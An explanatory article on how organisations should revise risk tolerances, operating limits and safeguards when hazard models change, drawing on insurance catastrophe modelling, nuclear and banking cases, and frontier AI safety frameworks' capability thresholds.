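# How to revise risk thresholds when the hazard model changes quickly

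## Risk tolerances, hazard models and the limits built on them

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which an organisation stops what it is doing or adds protection. An insurer may cap the number of houses it covers on one stretch of coast. A company developing artificial intelligence (AI) may promise stronger security for any model able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Neither can observe the danger directly, so each relies on a hazard model, which is an estimate, numerical or not, of how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. Hazard models change, sometimes a great deal in one revision, and a threshold that made sense under the old model may then protect people less than intended or restrict them for no good reason.

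A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm (insurers also say risk appetite). An operating limit is a rule that staff can apply from day to day, derived from the tolerance using the hazard model. For example, an insurer might set a tolerance of no more than a 0.5% chance each year of losing all its capital, and derive from it a limit of 10,000 policies in the coastal counties. An underwriter can check the limit against a list of policies, but needs a model to check whether the insurer is within its tolerance.

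### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers call their hazard models for natural disasters catastrophe models. Before these existed, some insurers doubled the largest loss on record, according to The Actuary's *Insights*. Past losses are a good guide to car accidents, which happen often enough for the record to cover nearly the whole range, but hurricanes are too rare for that. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew caused $20 billion in insured losses and bankrupted several insurers, according to *Catastrophe Models Property*, an overview from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators. The actuarial firm Milliman counts eleven insolvencies after Andrew and none after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which cost nearly three times as much after inflation. Milliman's *What is a catastrophe model?* attributes the difference to the models that insurers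 adopted in between. Insurers did adopt the models widely, but two storms are thin evidence of how much the models helped.

A catastrophe model replaces the short historical record with a long simulated one. It starts with a catalogue of thousands of invented but plausible events. Each hurricane in the catalogue has a strength, a size, a path and an annual rate, which is how often modellers expect such a storm. The model uses this catalogue to calculate the local intensity of each event, such as the peak wind speed at every insured address. The modelling firm RMS treats events and local intensity as separate modules, while NAIC groups both under "hazard", but the calculation is the same.

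The model then estimates damage using a damage function, an equation that converts wind speed into the expected share of a building's value lost, depending on its construction, age, height and roof. Engineers fit these functions to laboratory tests, surveys of wrecked buildings and insurers' claims records, according to Verisk's *About Catastrophe Models*. This is one of the less reliable parts of the model. Uncertainty is high because there are few events to learn from and many details affect how a building fares, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025).

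The last step applies the insurance terms. Suppose a house is insured for $300,000 and, according to the damage function, a simulated storm's winds destroy 20% of its value. The damage is $60,000. If the owner bears the first $6,000, the insurer pays $54,000. The insurer's loss from the storm is the sum of its payments for every house the storm reaches.

All of this depends on the exposure, meaning what could be lost, which for an insurer is the insured property. If the insurer does not know a building's age or exact location, the model uses a default value. Floods and wildfires can destroy one street and spare the next, so using a postcode instead of an address can make the result very inaccurate.

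A new version of the model can change any of these parts. After the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, for example, modellers began to include flooding that follows the wind and "demand surge", the jump in the price of labour and materials when a whole region rebuilds at once. These additions changed the modelled losses even though the houses were the same.

### Reading an exceedance curve

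Once the catalogue is complete, the model simulates many years, each with its own draw of storms, and totals the insurer's losses in each. Sorting those totals by size gives the exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. The figures below, invented for illustration, are for a small insurer with 10,000 similar coastal houses and a model that simulates 10,000 years.

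| Loss in one year | Simulated years with a larger loss | Exceedance probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,000 | 10% | 10 years |
| $40 million | 200 | 2% | 50 years |
| $60 million | 100 | 1% | 100 years |
| $90 million | 50 | 0.5% | 200 years |
| $150 million | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability. A 200-year loss can come in two successive years, or not at all for several centuries, although people often misread the return period as a timetable. If years are independent, an insurer with this curve has about a 14% chance of at least one loss above $90 million over 30 years.

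Insurers use two versions of the curve. The aggregate version, used in the table, counts the total loss from all events in a year, while the occurrence version counts only the largest single event. Insurers also calculate the average annual loss across all simulated years, which is the usual starting point for premiums. A point far along the curve is called the "probable maximum loss", a term explained in the modelling primer for regulators that accompanies NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025). The name is slightly misleading because the figure depends on the chosen return period and losses can exceed it. In the table, 50 simulated years have losses above the 200-year figure.

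The bottom rows are the least reliable. Only ten of the 10,000 simulated years exceed $150 million. Simulating more years would reduce the random error in that count, but it would not correct any error in the assumed storm rates.

### From tolerance to limit

Suppose the insurer in the table has $90 million of capital, and its board will accept at most a 0.5% chance of losing all of it in a year. (This example ignores premiums and other risks.) In the model, the 200-year loss on 10,000 houses is $90 million, or $9,000 per house, so the insurer is exactly at its tolerance and its operating limit is 10,000 houses. With $72 million of capital, the limit would be 8,000. This assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of houses, which is reasonable if the new houses are in the same places and of the same type as the old ones.

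The board chose the 0.5% in that calculation, and accountants can count the $90 million. The $9,000 comes entirely from the model, and it is the only one of the three numbers that a new software release can change overnight.

European law sets one risk tolerance for the whole insurance industry. Solvency II, created by *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), requires each insurer to hold a minimum amount of capital called the Solvency Capital Requirement. Article 101, set out in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, equates that minimum with the "value-at-risk" of the insurer's own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year. This means the insurer must hold enough that losses should exceed the requirement in only one year in 200. The article covers market, credit and operational risk as well as insurance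 claims, so a catastrophe model supplies one part of the total. Insurers must recalculate the requirement at least annually and monitor it in between, and some do so with their own supervisor-approved model.

Article 101 sets the confidence level at 99.5% but does not set an amount in euros, so when an insurer's hazard model changes, the capital it needs also changes without a legislative vote.

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, criticised the 1-in-200 standard by pointing out that 200 years ago Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars, and that storms, buildings, courts and finance have all changed since then. His objection applies most strongly to estimates of a 1-in-200 loss based on the historical record. A catastrophe model avoids part of this problem by simulating present-day storms striking present-day houses, but hardly anyone can check its results against experience.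 An insurer would need many centuries of unchanged conditions to learn whether its 200-year loss was right, so in practice the figure is only as good as the model.

### Many users of one model

Insurers use the output to set premiums and to decide how much reinsurance to buy, which is the cover they take out against their own large losses. The insurer in the table might buy cover for losses between $40 million, its 50-year loss, and $90 million. The reinsurer uses the same kind of output to price that cover, and the rating agency uses it to grade the insurer's financial strength. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Intro to Catastrophe Modeling* (2019) lists the requirements of A.M. Best, one such agency, among the standard uses, along with pricing and monitoring exposure.

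Regulators also use hazard models. In the United States, the formula for insurers' minimum capital has included hurricane and earthquake risk since 2013. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has also collected modelled wildfire losses since 2022 and data on severe thunderstorms since the end of 2024, both for information only. Banks, investment firms and governments use the models too.

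A single revision can therefore move a whole market. If a modelling firm raises its estimate of how often strong hurricanes reach Florida, an insurer there finds that its 200-year loss has risen and looks for more reinsurance. The reinsurer, which uses the same model, wants a higher price for the cover it already sells. The rating agency may ask both of them for more capital. Each is responding sensibly to its own figures, but because those figures come from the same model, they all react in the same direction at the same time.

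The size of this effect varies by peril. According to Milliman, established hurricane models give broadly similar totals for a large portfolio but can differ widely on a single house, while flood and wildfire models are newer and disagree more. Some insurers blend several models, which reduces the impact of a change in any one of them.

### The chain for AI

AI developers have built a similar chain in much less time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The documents that followed are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable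 models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

Frameworks and the writing about them use three kinds of threshold:

- A risk threshold is a risk tolerance in the sense used above, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.
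- A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed.
- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, and works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how risk tolerances and hazard models should connect. A developer starts with a tolerance, then builds a threat model, an account of how an AI ability would lead to harm, including who would use it, for what, and what might stop them. The developer uses the threat model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance, and that level becomes the capability threshold. If evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, show that a new model has reached the threshold, the developer must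 have safeguards in place that bring the risk back down, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that its model enables a cyberattack doing over $1 billion of damage. Its threat model contains 20 criminal groups, each of which would make one serious attempt a year with the model's help. The tolerance then allows each attempt a success rate of about 0.05%, because 20 times 0.05% is 1%. The developer should set the capability threshold at the level of hacking skill at which the model would raise the groups' success rate to that figure. If investigators then find that there are 40 such groups, the permissible success rate halves to 0.025%, and the developer should lower the threshold even though the AI model hasn't changed.

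*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on attackers and the defences they meet. The paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes early attempts to quantify how capabilities lead to harm. In one method, modellers estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed and how much damage results, then ask experts how far AI help would shift each estimate. A simulation turns the answers into a range for annual damage. The design resembles that of a catastrophe model, but the inputs are much weaker. Engineers can fit a damage function to claims records from real storms, whereas cyber modellers have benchmark scores, patchy incident reports and expert opinion. The workshop's participants regarded benchmarks as evidence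 that an ability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be.

### Thresholds without a stated tolerance

Most published frameworks define their risk tolerance incompletely or not at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Meta scored highest for defining any tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

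Several companies specified only part of a risk tolerance. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse of its models, xAI set the level at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept. Most capability thresholds were described in words, with phrases like "meaningful uplift" and no indication of how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI set a rare numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. It did not quantify the risk behind that threshold.

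Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a company with a carefully worked tolerance in an internal memo would get no credit for it. They also assessed Anthropic on a policy from May 2025 that the company replaced in February 2026. Even so, their basic finding has held up in later work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, and Jackson and colleagues described the thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. The four assessments are not fully independent, since Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI is an author of three of them, but the frameworks are public and it is easy to check whether they give a number.

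Other industries do publish numerical risk tolerances. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues, who cite both figures, see good reasons for AI developers to do the same. A tolerance fixed beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. It also lets a company compare cyber risk with biological risk on one scale. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a binding tolerance would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to state tolerances, use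 them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. That seems right while the estimates are this poor. Without the tolerance, though, no part of the scheme could show whether a capability threshold was in the right place.

A developer without a stated risk tolerance still has one in practice. Raman and colleagues observe that capability evaluations can encode a tolerance implicitly. However, outsiders cannot tell what it is. If a company raises a capability threshold, it may have learned that the attack is harder than it thought, or it may have become willing to accept more risk, and the published document can look the same in both cases.

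Some frameworks make this even less clear by using marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given the risk that others already pose. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every developer measures its risk relative to the others, total risk can rise without any company exceeding its own threshold.

The insurer in the earlier example is better placed because all its numbers are explicit. But if a revised model raises its 200-year loss from $90 million to $120 million, its 10,000 houses, its capital and its stated 0.5% tolerance are no longer consistent with each other, even though none of them has changed. An AI developer that learns of 20 more capable criminal groups has the same problem with fewer figures to work from. Both have to decide what a change in the hazard model should mean for their risk tolerance and for the limits they derived from it.

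## Working out what must change: the limit, the safeguards or the tolerance

Suppose an insurer has $1,000 million of capital, and its board will accept at most a 0.5% chance each year of losing more than that, which would ruin the company. In its catastrophe model, the chance that a year's losses exceed a large amount x, in millions of dollars, is

P(L > x) = (70.7 / x)²

At x = 1,000 this is 0.5%, which is exactly the insurer's tolerance. Under this formula, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely. That is a simplification, but actuaries often use curves of this general shape for very large losses.

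The modelling firm then releases a new version in which every simulated loss is 40% higher, perhaps because rebuilding costs more than the firm had assumed. A simulated year that used to cost $714 million now costs $1,000 million, so the chance of ruin is now the old model's chance of losses above $714 million. That is (70.7 / 714)², or 0.98% (about 1 in 102). The 40% rise in losses has almost doubled the chance of ruin.

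The insurer can respond in three ways. It can strengthen its safeguards by raising its capital to $1,400 million, which brings the chance of ruin back to 0.5%. Reinsurance for losses between $1,000 million and $1,400 million would have the same effect, provided the reinsurer pays. Alternatively, the insurer can tighten its operating limit and cut its exposure by 28.6%, which returns every loss to its old size. It can also combine the two, for example with $1,200 million of capital and a 14.3% cut. Or it can carry on as before and accept a 0.98% chance of ruin. Carrying on costs nothing this year and requires no paperwork, but it raises the insurer's tolerance even if the board never votes to do so.

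### Larger losses and more frequent ones

Now suppose the new version leaves the size of each event alone and makes events 40% more frequent. The result is quite different.

| | Losses 40% larger | Events 40% more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin if the insurer does nothing | 0.98% (1 in 102) | 0.70% (1 in 143) |
| Capital that restores 0.5% | $1,400 million | $1,183 million |
| Cut in exposure that restores 0.5% | 28.6% | 15.5% |

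A 40% increase in the frequency of events raises the chance of ruin in proportion, from 0.5% to 0.7%. The same increase in the size of losses multiplies it by 1.4 squared, or 1.96. The chance of ruin is also inversely proportional to the square of capital, so the insurer can offset the more frequent events by multiplying its capital by the square root of 1.4, or 1.183. This is why the capital figure in the right-hand column is lower.

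These results depend on the shape of the curve. If the chance of exceeding a given loss fell with the cube of its size, a 40% rise in losses would raise the chance of ruin from 0.5% to 1.37%. An insurer that knows only that the new model is "40% worse" can't tell whether it needs another $183 million or another $400 million.

### Five kinds of revision

A new hazard model usually arrives with other changes, and a revised policy may contain several at once. It helps to separate five kinds.

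| Kind of revision | Example for the insurer | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate | The model puts the chance of ruin at 0.98% instead of 0.5% | The same portfolio with the same capital has a different risk |
| Reworded threshold | "Coastal" becomes "within five miles of the sea", which is how underwriters already read it | Every portfolio passes or fails exactly as before |
| New indicator | Underwriters track total insured value instead of the number of policies | Staff measure something different to check the same tolerance |
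| Changed safeguards | The insurer buys $400 million of reinsurance | The hazard and the portfolio are the same, but the insurer can survive a larger loss |
| Changed tolerance | The board accepts a 0.98% chance of ruin | The riskiest position that the rules allow, run through the best current model, no longer matches the old tolerance |

To apply these tests, staff need a fixed set of sample portfolios, including some close to the limit. They run the samples through the old and new policies, changing one element at a time.

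Sample cases matter because a change can look like rewording when it isn't. Koessler and colleagues describe an example from US rocket launches, where the industry replaced separate limits for flying debris, toxic release and blast, each set at a risk of 30 in a million, with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits add up to 90 in a million, which is close to the new one. But a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would have failed under the old limits and passes under the new one.

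American nuclear regulators made several kinds of change in one revision. Sudden cooling by cold water can crack a reactor vessel, especially after years of radiation have made its steel brittle. In the 1980s the regulators accepted a yearly chance of five in a million of a crack through the vessel wall. Their model linked that tolerance to a measure of brittleness, expressed as a temperature, and they set the operating limit at 270°F for most parts of the vessel. Dickson, Kirk and Santos (2003), in *Latest Results of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Pressurized Thermal Shock*, re-estimated the risk at three plants. At 270°F, it was between 10 and about 700 times lower than the 1980s model implied.

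Much of the difference came from assumptions about flaws in the steel. The old model assumed every vessel had six very long cracks, all open to the inner surface, where they do the most harm. Researchers who examined steel from real vessels found many more flaws, but all were buried inside the metal.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then wrote a new rule, *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010). It uses the new estimate and a new indicator, with plants calculating brittleness by a different formula and comparing it with limits that vary by type of part and wall thickness. It also sets the tolerance at one in a million per reactor-year, five times stricter than before. Plants that choose the new rule must inspect their vessels with ultrasound to confirm that the flaws resemble those in the model, and other plants can still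 use the old rule. The new estimate allowed looser limits, while the stricter tolerance on its own would have tightened them, so comparing only the old and new temperature limits would not reveal that the tolerance had changed.

### How a change of tolerance can pass as a technical update

JPMorgan Chase changed its tolerance in the opposite direction in 2012, without announcing it. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had a limit on value-at-risk. In January, the office's trades in credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) exceeded that limit for four days. Analysts concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and the office hurriedly adopted another while still in breach, without the required regulatory approval.

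*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that JPMorgan's new model cut the measured risk by 50%, which ended the breach of the risk limit and left room for much riskier trading. In February 2012, another of the bank's measures indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, but staff dismissed it as "garbage". The bank later found that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and it went back to the old model in May. By the end of the year, the trades had lost at least $6.2 billion.

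Halving the measured risk lets traders take roughly twice the positions under the same limit, so by the old model's measure the office had doubled its tolerance, though officially it had only replaced an estimate. The analysts may have been right that the old model was too cautious, and the bad timing doesn't prove they acted in bad faith. But because the limit stayed the same on paper, nobody had to ask whether the bank wanted to take more risk. Staff ended some other breaches more openly, by raising the limit.

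The insurer could do something similar without changing its model. After the 40% revision, its 200-year loss is $1,400 million, well above its capital, but its 100-year loss is $990 million. If managers switch the board's regular report from the 200-year loss to the 100-year loss, perhaps to match a rating agency's format, the report will show losses within capital again. The switch doubles the tolerance from 0.5% to 1%, although it looks like only a change of indicator.

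Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and asking a different assessor to estimate each one, to counter the temptation to produce low estimates. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to aim for a convenient total.

### Whether the tolerance should stay fixed

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) wrote in a report for the US nuclear regulator that decisions about acceptable risk are often the weak or missing link in managing hazardous technology. When a hazard model changes, the simplest policy is to keep the tolerance fixed and adjust the limit and the safeguards.

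There is a good argument for this. The model estimates how likely ruin is, while the 0.5% tolerance is the risk of ruin the board is prepared to impose on policyholders, staff and shareholders. Learning that storms do more damage is no reason to think ruin matters less. If the tolerance rises whenever the estimate does, it doesn't limit anything. A board that accepts 0.98% only because the new model gives that figure would, by the same reasoning, have to accept 2% if the next revision gave 2%.

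A fixed level also has practical advantages. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, notes that it gives designers a clear target and lets regulators settle questions of value once, when they set the standard, so that technical staff can check compliance mechanically. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance.

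Fischhoff nevertheless rejects a single fixed level, arguing that people choose between courses of action and accept or refuse the risks that come with them. A driver may take a larger risk to pass a slow car, yet avoid a smaller one by waiting until well after the bars close to drive home, if waiting is easy. On this view, it makes little sense to set a tolerance without considering how hard the risk is to reduce, and a new hazard model can change that. Under the old model, the insurer could have reduced its chance of ruin from 0.98% to 0.5% by raising its capital by $286 million, from $714 million to $1,000 million. Under the new model, the same reduction requires a $400 million increase.

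An example shows how far this could justify a looser tolerance. Suppose capital costs 10% a year, and the board originally added capital until the last million dollars was just worth its cost. That million cost $100,000 a year and lowered the chance of ruin by one in 100,000, so the board was treating ruin as a $10 billion harm. Under the new model, another million lowers the chance of ruin by almost two in 100,000 for the same cost. On these assumptions, the board should therefore add capital until it has about $1,251 million, which leaves a 0.63% chance of ruin.

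The cost objection has some merit, but it supports a tolerance of 0.63% with a quarter more capital, not staying at $1,000 million and accepting 0.98%.

It also matters who saves the money and who bears the risk. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Shareholders would gain from holding less capital, but policyholders might go unpaid after a bad storm. By his standard, the looser tolerance would have to benefit policyholders too, for example through lower premiums.

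Many safety regulators set two levels of risk, which lets cost affect decisions without moving the upper level. Above the upper level, risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". If the insurer had set an upper level of 1% before the revision, a 0.98% chance of ruin would be just below it, but the insurer would still have to buy any reasonably priced protection.

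Another objection is that the board may have chosen its old tolerance to suit the old model. *Catastrophe Risk Governance and Management* (2013), from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reported that many of the insurers it reviewed allowed for hazards missing from their models by using a longer return period than the required minimum. Suppose the board would accept a 0.5% chance of ruin but had set 0.4%, a 250-year standard, because its model left out floods. If the 40% increase comes from adding floods, keeping the 0.4% counts them twice, and the insurer would need $1,565 million of capital instead of $1,400 million.

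The reactor rule shows the opposite problem. It paired its 1980s tolerance of five in a million with a model that exaggerated the danger, so the real risk at the limit was probably much lower. Keeping the same tolerance with a more realistic model would have removed that hidden safety margin.

This objection is sound, and the best answer is to state the margin separately from the tolerance. A board that writes "0.5%, plus an allowance for floods" can drop the allowance once the model includes floods and keep the 0.5%. Raman and colleagues recommend explicit safety margins for AI thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them. Ziosi and colleagues found, however, that developers often leave them out.

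Benefits can change as well. Coastal insurance may become more valuable to homeowners if other insurers withdraw, and an AI model may help defenders more than its developer expected. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a higher tolerance, though benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators used figures from aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

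Regulators expect some of these considerations to affect the tolerance. APRA told boards to take account of their access to capital and the cost and availability of reinsurance, and to satisfy themselves that the remaining risk was "truly within" their appetite. A board may therefore have good reasons to change its tolerance after a model revision, but the revised model provides evidence for at most one of them, the higher cost of protection. The others need separate evidence about benefits or about margins in the old model. The sensible default is to hold the tolerance fixed, change the limit or the safeguards, and treat any change of tolerance as a separate decision with its own stated reasons. Averaging the old and new models, as some insurers do for a time, affects how quickly the limit moves but doesn't determine what the tolerance should be.

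### The five kinds in an AI framework

The AI developer in the earlier example tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. It expected 20 criminal groups to make one attempt a year each, and set its capability threshold at a 0.05% chance of success per attempt. Investigators now count 28 groups. This new estimate raises the frequency of attempts by 40%, and the risk at the threshold from 1% to 1.4%. The developer has the same choices as the insurer. It can lower the capability threshold to the skill at which each attempt succeeds about 0.036% of the time, or add safeguards, such as identity checks, that keep eight of the 28 groups from using the model. It can also accept the 1.4% risk, which would change its tolerance. Raising the damage figure in its policy from $1 billion to $2 billion would change the tolerance too, even if the 1% stayed the same.

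The developer might also replace its hacking benchmark with an exercise on a simulated company network. This is a new indicator, so the developer needs to find which score on it corresponds to a 0.05% success rate. It can start by testing the same AI models on both the benchmark and the exercise. If it simply picks a score that its next model happens to fall below, it may have changed its tolerance without knowing it. A threshold that had only been reworded would give every tested model the same result as before.

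Real frameworks make these distinctions hard to draw. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set that way would not change even if the number of criminal groups doubled. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state the most risk they will accept in each area separately from the indicators they use to monitor that risk. If a developer did this and also published its estimate of the risk at the threshold before and after each revision, outsiders could see why the threshold had moved.

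A developer that limits marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, can change its tolerance without editing its policy. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, rivals' models and a company's own previous model. For example, a developer might allow each new model to add at most 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the previous model. Five successive models that each add 0.2 points would all pass, but together they would add a full percentage point.

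A revision to severity would be harder for the developer to handle than the extra criminal groups. Suppose investigators conclude that each successful attack does 40% more damage than they had thought. Attacks that would have cost between $714 million and $1 billion now exceed $1 billion, but the developer doesn't know how many of those to expect. If cyber losses followed the insurer's curve, the developer's 1% risk would become 1.96%. If instead a loss twice as large were half as likely, the risk would become 1.4%. The insurer's catastrophe model already includes a loss curve, while the developer would have to estimate one from a small number of large attacks.

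## Noticing that a hazard model is out of date

An insurer learns that its hazard model has changed when the modelling firm sends a new version, but by then the old one may have been wrong for years. A surprising loss can show that a model is out of date, which is how insurers found out in the best-known cases. Evidence can also come from new science or from gradual changes in what the model takes as given, such as the number of houses on the coast or the cost of repairing a roof.

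### Losses that exposed a gap

Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, many weather experts thought the worst possible US hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, take that figure from the rating agency A.M. Best. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm AIR, recalled an even lower one, about $7 billion, in Business Insurance. Andrew cost $15.5 billion, according to Property Claim Services, which collects loss figures for the industry. (NAIC's overview gives $20 billion.)

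Nine insurers failed as a direct result, and a tenth failed when Florida charged the surviving companies for the unpaid claims. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites two higher counts, at least 11 failures according to official sources and at least 16 according to the Insurance Information Institute, whose count covers 1992 and 1993. By early 1993, another 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew a total of 844,433 Florida policies.

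Many of these companies had no catastrophe model and estimated future losses from their own past claims. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, describe how insurers once stuck pins in maps to avoid covering too many houses on one stretch of coast. Most had stopped by the 1960s and 1970s, because it was slow and large losses were rare. AIR's catalogue already contained Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion, and within hours of Andrew's landfall the firm estimated a loss of up to $13 billion. Most of the industry didn't believe the estimate. AIR sells models, so it benefits from this account, but the $40 billion figure comes from documentation it wrote in 1992.

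The Northridge earthquake hit Los Angeles in January 1994, and insurers took a year and a half to learn how much it had cost them. Property Claim Services estimated the cost at $2.5 billion that February, then raised its estimate eight times, to $12.5 billion by July 1995 (Roth, 1998, *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*). Insurance Journal (2001) later put the payments at $15.3 billion, almost four times all the earthquake premiums California insurers collected from 1969 to 1994.

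About two-thirds of the insured loss was residential. Insurers had tracked how much property they covered across the Los Angeles Basin and assumed that commercial buildings would account for most of the damage, according to RMS (2014). The earthquake came from a fault that nobody had recognised because it doesn't reach the surface, and welds in steel-framed buildings failed unexpectedly.

California required homeowners' insurers to offer earthquake cover as well, so an insurer that wanted no more earthquake risk had to stop selling homeowners' policies. Roth reports that up to 90% of insurers stopped or restricted sales of new homeowners' policies. The California Earthquake Authority's *Northridge earthquake remembered* reports that insurers with nearly 95% of the market had done so by 1995.

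Insurers were already using catastrophe models widely when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Those models did not allow for the city's levees failing, according to BRINK's *How To Avoid a Catastrophe Model Failure*, so the modelled loss from a breach was effectively zero. Katrina caused $81 billion of insured and uninsured damage, according to the National Park Service's *Hurricane Andrew*. But Churney and Ma found that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the 2004 and 2005 seasons, none because of Katrina. An insurer with enough capital for a severe windstorm could apparently survive a flood it had not modelled.

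Hurricane Harvey stalled over Texas in 2017 and did most of its damage through rain, much of it far from the coast. Hurricane models of the time dealt mainly with wind and storm surge, so an insurer could have estimated Harvey's winds perfectly and still missed most of the damage. Ordinary US homeowners' policies exclude floods, which may help explain why modellers had neglected rain for so long.

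Northridge, Katrina and Harvey each involved a cause of loss that the models left out or barely represented. BRINK describes similar omissions for the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, in which an unknown fault shook wet soil until it behaved like liquid, and for Superstorm Sandy, which flooded underground garages in New York in 2012.

### How little one event proves

Suppose an insurer's current model gives a certain kind of storm a 1-in-100 chance each year, and a rival model gives it 1 in 25. The insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is right and a 90% chance that the current model is. Then the storm strikes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is right becomes

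(0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.004 / 0.013 ≈ 31%

The storm was four times as likely under the rival model as under the current one, but the insurer began with odds of nine to one against the rival, so the current model is still more likely to be right. Over a longer period, the years without a storm are also evidence.

| What the insurer observes | Chance that the rival is right |
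|---|---|
| No storm in ten years | 8% |
| One storm in ten years | 25% |
| One storm in one year | 31% |
| Two storms in ten years | 58% |

Each quiet year lowers the odds on the rival model by only about 3%, so after a single storm it would take about 45 quiet years to bring its probability back down to 10%.

The insurer can average the models' estimates instead of picking one model, weighting each estimate by the chance that its model is right. This gives a 1.3% annual chance of a storm at the start and 1.9% after one storm. One storm therefore justifies raising the estimate by about half, far less than the fourfold increase from switching to the rival model.

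A company that watches many hazards should also expect surprises. If it insures 20 independent regions, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a severe storm each year, at least one region will have such a storm in about 18% of years, so managers who replace a model whenever this happens will often discard a good one.

These results depend on the current model having given the event a non-negligible probability. If it had given the storm a 1 in 10,000 chance, a single storm would have raised the rival model's probability from 10% to 98%. Katrina's flood was closer to this case. One breach was enough to show that the models needed to account for levees, although it was weak evidence of how often levees fail.

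### Evidence that arrives before the loss

Insurers could tell that Florida had grown without waiting for a hurricane. The value of insured coastal property there rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, or almost 8% a year, according to Lecomte and Gahagan. An insurer using 1980 claims to estimate 1993 losses would have had to multiply them by about 2.6 just to allow for the extra property and higher values.

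Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, made this point three months after the storm. She argued that Andrew was not a freak storm, because its winds were about as strong as those of Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989 and cost insurers $4.2 billion. The difference was that Andrew hit Dade County, which had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. The National Hurricane Center later upgraded Andrew to Category 5, the top of its scale, so the two storms were less alike than Clark thought. But her explanation relied on population figures that any insurer could have looked up before the storm.

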